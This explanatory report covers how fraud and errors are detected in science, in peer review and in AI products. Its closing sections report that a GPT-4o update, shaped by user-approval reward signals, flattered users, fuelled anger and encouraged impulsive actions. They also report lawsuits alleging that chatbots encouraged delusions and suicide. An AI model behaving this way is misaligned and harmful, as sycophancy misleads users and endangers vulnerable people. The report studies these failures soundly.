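Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers in a dataset should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent numbers often get these proportions wrong. But Crone and Green explain that the law works only for data that span a wide range, and that a test needs at least 250 observations. Ratings on a seven-point scale span too narrow a range, so the law has little use in psychology.

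Crone and Green also warn that many of these methods were developed after someone already suspected fabrication, and may work less well on papers that nobody suspects. Simple arithmetic gives another reason for caution. Suppose an editor screens 1,000 papers, of which ten are fabricated, with a test that flags 80 percent of fabricated papers and 4 percent of honest ones. The test flags eight fabricated papers and about 40 honest ones, so only one flagged paper in six is fabricated:

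share of flagged papers that are fabricated = 8 ÷ (8 + 40) ≈ 17 percent

If the editor applies the same test to 1,000 papers, 100 of which are fabricated, it flags 80 fabricated papers and 36 honest ones. About 69 percent of the flagged papers are now fabricated, although the test has not improved. A test that works well on suspicious papers can therefore produce mostly false alarms when an editor applies it to every paper.

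In 2017 Carlisle applied his baseline test to 5,087 published trials, including some from the New England Journal of Medicine. The journal's editors looked into 11 of its trials that he had flagged. Ten involved harmless reporting slips or mistakes in Carlisle's own analysis. The eleventh was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose staff had not assigned all participants at random. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version in 2018. The test had found a serious problem that reviewers had missed, but none of the 11 cases turned out to be fabrication.

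### Scanning text and images

Plagiarism software searches for strings of words that match earlier publications. Some authors evade it by running copied text through a program that replaces words with synonyms. The program often replaces technical terms too, so "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov named these "tortured phrases" in 2021.

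Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for a growing list of such phrases. People then read the flagged papers and decide whether to report them, since a single odd phrase may come from a clumsy translation. The method works well on text from the crude paraphrasing programs of the 2010s, but a modern language model can reword a passage without garbling its technical terms.

Detectors that judge whether text is AI-written by its style can be much less fair. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may do better, but an editor who had rejected papers because of these seven would mainly have penalised people for writing in a second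 language.

Image scanning is more advanced. A program extracts the figures from a manuscript, separates them into panels and compares every panel with every other, including rotated and flipped versions. A paper with 40 panels has 780 pairs to compare, which helps explain why human readers miss copies. Some programs also compare the panels with images from earlier papers. An editor then reviews the matches and asks the authors for the original files.

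The American Association for Cancer Research began using one such program, Proofig, in 2021, on manuscripts that its journals were close to accepting. By May 2022 it had scanned 1,367 manuscripts, and editors had contacted authors about possible duplications in 208 of them. Authors withdrew four manuscripts. Most of the other authors had made mistakes they could correct or had a good explanation. Editors therefore contacted about 50 groups of authors for each manuscript withdrawn. That may be acceptable, since correcting an honest mistake before publication is useful and an email does authors little harm.

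These programs can also find copies that a skilled person overlooks. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David checked several hundred papers from one toxicology journal by eye and then ran the program Imagetwin on them. It found nearly all of the 63 suspect papers he had identified and 41 that he had missed. But a program that looks for copies can't detect a newly generated fake image or a genuine image with a false label.

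### Carlisle's audit of 526 trials

The most informative systematic check so far used raw data. Carlisle, by then an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He published the results in 2021 as *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained enough false data to make the whole trial untrustworthy.

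For 373 trials he had only the manuscript, with its averages and summary tables. For the other 153 he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient.

| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Manuscript and patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| All trials | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

He found false data about 27 times as often when he had the spreadsheets. Inventing hundreds of believable patients is much harder than inventing a believable average. Some spreadsheets contained blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another, which left no visible trace in the summary tables.

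Part of the gap comes from how the journal chose the trials. At first it asked for patient data mainly when something about a manuscript seemed wrong, and later it asked for them routinely for trials from some countries. The 153 trials therefore probably contained false data more often than the rest. If Carlisle's judgments were correct, at least 14 percent of all submitted trials contained false data, because he found that many even though he lacked the spreadsheets for most trials. The true share is probably below 44 percent.

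He made the judgments himself, and investigations did not confirm every one, so the audit's false-alarm rate is unknown. Some of the data he called false may have come from careless copying rather than fraud. Even so, selection and mistakes can hardly explain the whole difference between 2 and 44 percent. Many of the 373 trials probably contained false data that he could not see.

The audit also caught the trials before *Anaesthesia* published them, but other journals may still have published them. A rejected author can send the same manuscript to a journal that never asks for patient data, much as Fujii moved from anaesthesia journals to other specialties.

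Kennedy points out that drug companies running trials for regulators already keep secure copies of the original data, record every change and accept inspections. Most academic laboratories do none of this. He argues that such controls should prevent fraud as well as reveal it, because a researcher can't secretly alter a file when the system records who changed it.

### What workplace fraud adds

None of these studies can show how much sooner a systematic check finds a fraud than a tip does, because researchers rarely know when a scientific fraud began or when someone first noticed it. Investigators of workplace theft and corruption have better dates because they can often trace a scheme through the accounts to the first false payment.

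The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects such cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5 percent lasted more than five years.

Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed about a quarter of all the frauds. Customers, suppliers and others also sent tips. As in science, people close to the work noticed more than formal checks detected.

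| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
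| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 months |

ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That figure compares the fastest method in the table, surveillance at six months, with the slowest, the police at 24. Internal audit, management review and document examination are also active methods, but the frauds they uncovered had lasted as long as those found by accident. The three fastest methods, which usually run continuously or at short, regular intervals, together found only 10 percent of the cases.

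The fast methods may also find easier frauds. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, compared with 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. If account reconciliation caught only ordinary employees, the frauds it found would last about eight months, as ACFE reports, even if the method had no advantage in speed. Duration also varied by type of scheme. Theft of cash on hand lasted nine months and false financial statements lasted 24, and counting the cash will not reveal false accounts.

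Selection has the opposite effect at the bottom of the table. When the police alert an organisation to a fraud, its own staff and controls have usually already missed it. Such frauds would have lasted a long time however they were discovered, so their 24 months can't be blamed on slow police work.

The size of the losses is weak evidence that continuous checks catch more than petty theft. In ACFE's detailed table, frauds found through account reconciliation, one such check, had a median loss of $163,000, slightly more than the $138,000 for frauds found through tips. The evidence is weak because a chart in the same report gives different losses for several detection methods.

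Comparing whole organisations is a fairer test because it includes every detected fraud, not just those that one method caught. Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, against 17 months for those without one. ACFE also found that proactive data monitoring, surprise audits and management review were each associated with frauds that were roughly half as long and half as costly. Companies that adopt such controls probably differ in other ways, such as having better managers, and the data exclude undetected frauds. Active checks probably speed up detection, but by less than the fourfold difference between surveillance and the police suggests.

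## How much reviewers can check

Every check described so far takes somebody's time. At about a minute per paper, Bik needed roughly 340 hours to check just the images in 20,621 papers. Throughput is the number of items that a reviewer or a review system can check properly in a given time. When more work arrives than reviewers can check properly, they either let it wait, which lengthens response latency, or check it less carefully, which lengthens detection latency because the failures they miss go into use.

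### Errors planted on purpose

Three experiments measured how many errors ordinary peer reviewers catch. In each, researchers added errors to manuscripts, sent the manuscripts to a journal's reviewers and counted how many the reviewers mentioned.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented trial in which the drug propranolol seemed to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39 percent of the major errors, those who recommended revision identified 30 percent, and the 15 who recommended acceptance identified 17 percent. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

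Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of them. No reviewer mentioned more than five, according to an early summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). The researchers tested whether reviewers would do better if they couldn't see the authors' names or had to sign their reports, and neither change helped. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

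The largest experiment also tested training, which made little difference. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

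| Experiment | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers reported more errors than those who didn't, so stopping early can't be the main reason the counts are low. The planted errors were flaws of method that a reader could find in the text. Well-made fabricated data can't be detected that way, and reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of them.

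Editors usually ask more than one reviewer. If each finds 30 percent of the errors and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together will find 51 percent and three will find 66 percent. In practice, some errors are much easier to find than others. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers spotted the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often. If each reviewer had a 60 percent chance of finding each error in the easier half and no chance of finding the rest, the average would still be 30 percent, but three reviewers together would find only 47 percent, and adding more reviewers could never raise the total above 50 percent.

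A more recent test, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, used 119 real manuscripts reporting randomised trials, with no planted errors. Two experts judged whether each manuscript gave adequate information on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome. The journals' usual reviewers agreed with the experts on an average of 5.03 points, compared with the 4.5 expected from coin tosses. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had a short online course and a checklist, agreed on 6.39. The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them about each point. Still, a checklist seems to help more than general training.

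### Hours and reviewers

A review takes a few hours. In one trial at the BMJ, reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A 2018 survey by Publons, a company that kept records of reviewing, found that the median review took five hours and that a tenth of reviewers wrote about half of all reviews. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide worked more than 100 million hours in 2020. A few hours is enough time to read a paper and think about its argument, but rarely enough to reproduce its results from the raw data.

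The pressure is easiest to see at the big AI conferences, which review thousands of papers at once. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and had about 20,500 reviewers. AAAI received about 23,700 for its 2026 meeting, up from about 13,000 the year before. If every NeurIPS paper got four reviews, each reviewer would have written about four on average. That would take eight hours at the BMJ's pace and 21 hours at the pace in the Publons survey.

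Conferences such as ICML and ICLR have kept up with submissions partly by requiring authors to review. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of papers, but the number of experienced reviewers may not.

AI adds to reviewers' load by making manuscripts quicker to produce. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. Clear, thorough prose used to suggest to reviewers that a paper took months of careful work, but a language model can now write that way for any paper. Kostakos therefore wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. This is an opinion paper and doesn't measure how many such manuscripts people submit, but the submission counts at the conferences make the worry reasonable.

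A conference has to announce its decisions on a fixed date, so too many papers will lead to less thorough reviews rather than longer waits. Complaints about published papers have no such deadline, so they can pile up.

### Why waits grow sharply near capacity

Suppose that a publisher's integrity team can close 100 cases a month. In the simplest model of a queue:

average time from arrival to closure = 1 ÷ (cases the team can close per month − cases arriving per month)

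With 90 arrivals a month, the average case takes a tenth of a month, or about three days. With 99 arrivals, which is 10 percent more, it takes a month, or ten times as long.

| Arrivals per month | Average number of open cases | Average time to closure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.6 days |
| 80 | 4 | 1.5 days |
| 90 | 9 | 3 days |
| 95 | 19 | 6 days |
| 99 | 99 | 30 days |
| 110 | grows by 10 a month | grows without limit |

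The team works as fast with 99 complaints arriving each month as with 90, but it recovers from busy spells much more slowly at 99. If 20 extra complaints arrive at once, a team with 90 regular arrivals has room for ten more cases a month and clears the extra ones in two months. A team with 99 has room for only one more, so it needs 20 months, and another busy spell will probably come first. Quiet weeks don't make up for this, because the team can't close complaints before they arrive.

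If 110 complaints arrive each month, the team never catches up. After a year, about 120 cases are waiting, and a new complaint takes more than a month to reach the front. After five years, 600 cases are waiting, and a new complaint takes six months to reach the front.

In the model, complaints arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The team handles cases one at a time in order of arrival, and the time each case takes varies randomly, with many short cases and a few long ones. Nobody withdraws a complaint, and the team's speed never changes.

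Most of these assumptions don't hold in real cases. Complaints often come in batches, which lengthens delays. Mol's team alone first wrote to journals about 351 papers in 2022. More predictable work shortens delays. If every case took exactly the same time, the average delay at 99 arrivals a month would be about two weeks instead of a month. The figures in the table are also long-run averages. A team that started with no open cases and received 99 a month would take decades to settle at a one-month delay, so it could work close to its limit for years before anyone could tell from its delays.

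The least realistic assumption is that people work at a constant speed. An overloaded editor may close cases faster by looking at them less closely, and the average delay will then fall even though the checking has become worse.

It isn't clear how much of the 38-month median wait in Mol's cohort comes from overload. Much of that time probably passed while editors waited for universities or lawyers, and hiring more editors would not shorten those waits. Overload also seems unlikely to explain why six papers were still unretracted nine months after journals agreed to retract them. But when a team is near its limit, a small increase in capacity shortens delays considerably. With 99 cases arriving a month, raising monthly capacity from 100 cases to 110 cuts the average delay from a month to less than three days. AI might provide that extra capacity, if it doesn't create more work than it removes.

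### What happened when AI tripled the code

The best-documented example of AI doing both comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers propose each code change as a "pull request", which colleagues can inspect before it joins the product.

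The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company also produced more pull requests over this period.

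| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | about 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89 | about 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | about 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | about 99 |

The number of changes with written comments from human reviewers rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human had reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

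Some work also queued. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to approval, even after the researchers adjusted for size. But the company mostly avoided a long queue by letting work bypass its human reviewers.

Although more faults could have got through, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. One explanation is that the AI reviewers were effective. Another is that the human reviews had not been catching much, which would fit the planted-error experiments.

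A third possibility is that the code has faults nobody has found yet. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. The same censoring makes journals appear to retract recent scientific papers quickly. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may see smaller changes.

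### AI as a reviewer of research

Newer AI models have done better on tests of finding errors in scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them. Only 6 percent of the errors it reported were among those 91, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had reported yet.

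Later that year, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the newer GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the second counted many minor slips. But how often a checker's reports are right determines whether it saves editors time or adds to their work.

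In 2026 several conferences tried AI feedback on a large scale. STOC, a leading meeting in theoretical computer science, and ICML both used a Google tool. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92 percent of participants found its feedback helpful, and that 35 percent of theory authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Errors fixed before publication never enter use, so this is the best time to catch them. The pilots didn't show how many errors the tool missed, since authors can't report errors they don't know about.

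AAAI gave reviewers and authors AI reviews alongside the human ones for its 2026 meeting and then surveyed both groups. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, but a review that seems thorough can still miss an important error. Nearly half (49 percent) thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14 percent disagreed.

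*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made a stricter comparison, in which 45 expert scientists judged individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. They judged that 82 percent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so AI can find real problems that a human panel overlooks. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that humans had criticised, but made only 46 percent of the humans' specific criticisms.

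A test's results also depend on who supplies the right answers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and checked against the source papers. Each proposal is labelled with the original reviewers' soundness scores. This is a practical way to build a large test, but a model that spots a flaw the reviewers missed may lose marks for it.

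#### Choosing between research proposals

Reviewers also have to judge which work is worth doing, and there may be no clear right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

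The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Random guessing would score 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so most models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 percent right. That implies it got only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal sticks to the question.

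Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks. Skill at those tasks has apparently not carried over to judging proposals. Given the margins, though, these scores don't establish that the two models are worse judges than Fable 5.

The human result is also relevant to throughput. Researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement reached 68 percent among the preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from differences in judgment and others from misreading a proposal. Two quick opinions may therefore be less useful than one opinion that two people have taken the time to discuss. The test measures taste in research rather than error-finding, so a model that does badly on it could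 still be very good at finding a wrong equation.

### When the reviewer misses what the author's tools missed

Authors increasingly use AI to check their work before they submit it. If the journal then uses a similar model, the second check may add little, however fast it is.

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors. The author's AI tool finds 80 of them, and the author corrects those. The journal then runs its own AI reviewer, which also finds 80 percent of the errors in a typical draft. If its misses are unrelated to those of the author's tool, it will find 16 of the remaining 20, and four errors will be published. If it misses exactly the same errors, it will find none, and all 20 will be published. A test on ordinary drafts would give the journal's reviewer the same 80 percent score in both cases.

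In the constant-rate model used earlier, if readers find each of those 20 errors at a rate of 0.1 per year, the average detection latency is ten years. An AI reviewer that can't detect these errors leaves that average unchanged, even if it finishes in a minute. But if readers trust the AI review and check half as much, the rate falls to 0.05 and the average rises to 20 years. A faster review also lets the errors reach readers sooner.

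Real models share some but not all of their blind spots. In the study of Nature-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. Reviewers who raise the same points probably also overlook many of the same points, though the study measured only the criticisms they made.

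*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Using an AI reviewer from a different company may therefore help less than hoped.

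Giving the reviewer different evidence could help more. Carlisle found far more false data when he had patients' records than when he had only the manuscript, and a model that reruns an author's code can catch faults that can't be found by reading the text. Human reviewers can also catch some of what the AI misses, if they have time left for the papers it has passed. A journal could measure how much a second reviewer adds by planting errors in manuscripts, as the BMJ did. It would remove the errors that a typical author's tool can find, then count how many of the rest the reviewer catches.

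## How long AI failures lasted after release

AI companies have published only a few accounts detailed enough to show how long it took to notice faults that reviewers had missed before release. Seven well-documented faults, one at OpenAI and six at Anthropic, lasted between four days and five weeks. That is quick by the standards of scientific journals, but most of the seven made a popular product noticeably worse, so users complained. Companies have taken much longer to respond to harm to vulnerable users, and some errors came to light only because someone went looking for them.

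### Seven faults with known dates

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The dates for the corrupted output come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Claude Code is its tool for programmers.

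| Fault | In use from | Who noticed | Confirmed publicly | Fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Some testers before release, then users and staff by 27 April | by 2 May | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users | 9 September | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August 2025 | Users | by 17 September | 2 September | 8 days |
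| Compiler fault in Claude's choice of words | 26 August 2025 | Users | 9 September | 5 September | 10 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after release | 23 April | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning history | 26 March 2026 | Users | 23 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: limit on length of replies | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic's own tests | 23 April | 20 April | 4 days |

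Anthropic fixed all six of its faults before it publicly confirmed them as faults. Until it confirmed them, a user who suspected that Claude had become worse had no official way to check.

How long a fault lasts is also a poor measure of its harm. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT during the flattery problem, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A five-day fault in a product of that size can reach more people than a 30-day fault that affects a small share of requests.

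### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

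The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people on the old version. The users given the update seemed to like it. But people often like being agreed with, so a test that measures approval will tend to favour a flattering model. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of its release tests measured this kind of flattery, called sycophancy.

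Some expert testers who tried the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

If the testers' unease counts as detection, the detection latency was zero and the whole delay came from the decision to release the model anyway. Similarly, Fujii's 2003 paper came out three years after the letter that questioned his data. The testers' warning was much vaguer than that letter, though, because they disliked the model's tone and style but did not specifically identify flattery as the problem.

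OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched the reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions early.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

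In August and September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and the faults were in the systems that deliver its answers, not in the models themselves.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for most of August, but 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers caused the second fault, which put odd characters or broken code into answers.

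The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes interfered with the step that picks the most likely next words. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from the previous December had accidentally hidden the fault until a change in late August exposed it. It had therefore been in the system for at least eight months, though most of its known damage occurred in less than three weeks.

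Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were describing. One reason, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will miss a mistake that the model later corrects, but a user watching the model work may notice it. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to evidence in conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

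Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The routing fault affected so few requests in early August that we can't tell how many of the early complaints were about it. In its status notice on 9 September, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

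### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations after these faults. Six months later, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time because of three changes to Claude Code.

The first change was a deliberate response to users who had found that Claude Code thought for so long that it appeared to freeze. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Its tests had already shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. They soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and the company restored the old default after 34 days.

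The second was a coding mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made a change. To save money and time, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later step of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less access to the reasons for its choices.

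This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product every day. It appeared only in sessions left idle, a case testers can easily skip. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code. The model found the bug when it could also see the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a stronger reviewer with more context could have prevented the fault. But the engineers already knew the code contained a bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the model would flag bugs in correct code.

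The third change instructed the model to keep its text short, with a limit of 25 words between actions. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no harm. While investigating the other complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

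Small drops are hard to see in a test of ordinary size. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of the tasks in a test, and engineers compare two versions on separate sets of *n* tasks. The typical chance difference between their scores is:

standard error = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*)

With 500 tasks for each version, this is 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of three points could easily be mistaken for chance. To detect such a drop four times out of five, engineers would need about 3,700 tasks for each version, or fewer if they gave both versions the same tasks. Someone who runs many tests will also sometimes find a drop by chance. Anthropic found the same drop in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

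The instruction lasted only four days, probably because Anthropic was already looking for problems at the time of release. The reasoning change lasted 34 days, even though Anthropic had made it on purpose and users had complained almost immediately.

Customers saw the episode less favourably. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, called the month Anthropic took to explain the problem "crummy" and said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 3 percent, because it combines defects, security problems and the share of tasks completed, while Anthropic's comes from one test of one change.

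### Why early complaints look like normal variation

In both years, Anthropic said it had struggled to tell the first reports from normal variation in feedback. This can happen even when a company takes complaints seriously.

Suppose users are normally unhappy with 5 percent of a chatbot's answers, and a new fault ruins one answer in every hundred. The share of bad answers rises to 5.95 percent. Someone who asks 50 questions a week will get an average of about three bad answers instead of 2.5, a difference no single user could reliably notice.

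In principle, the company could detect the fault from feedback. In a random sample of 100,000 rated answers, chance alone would usually move the 5 percent figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a jump of almost a full point would stand out. But feedback also changes when new customers arrive, people attempt harder tasks, or one widely shared complaint encourages others. If these influences often move the figure by a point from week to week, they will hide the fault.

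Engineers could detect the fault by looking separately at the requests that went to the wrong servers, where the rate of bad answers would be far above 5 percent. But they can do this only once they suspect the servers. Kranke and his colleagues had an easier task with Fujii's trials, because his name was on every one.

Faults are harder to find when they overlap. Each of the three Claude Code changes affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fixing one would not have stopped the complaints about the others.

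### Harms that build up slowly

A programmer whose tool stops working well has good reason to complain, but a person whose chatbot encourages a delusion may value the conversations and rate them highly. The complaint then has to come from a relative or doctor, who may not see the messages until something terrible has happened.

Reports of such cases go back at least to March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* described a man who had died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of using Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI added some protections for teenagers but let minors hold open-ended conversations until November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death.

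OpenAI acted sooner in a later case. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls in September.

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. They alleged that ChatGPT had driven even people with no earlier mental health problems to suicide and harmful delusions (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) blamed OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o hurriedly and without proper testing. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024, 18 months before the suits. In December, the heirs of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft over a murder-suicide that they linked to a man's "paranoid delusions" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

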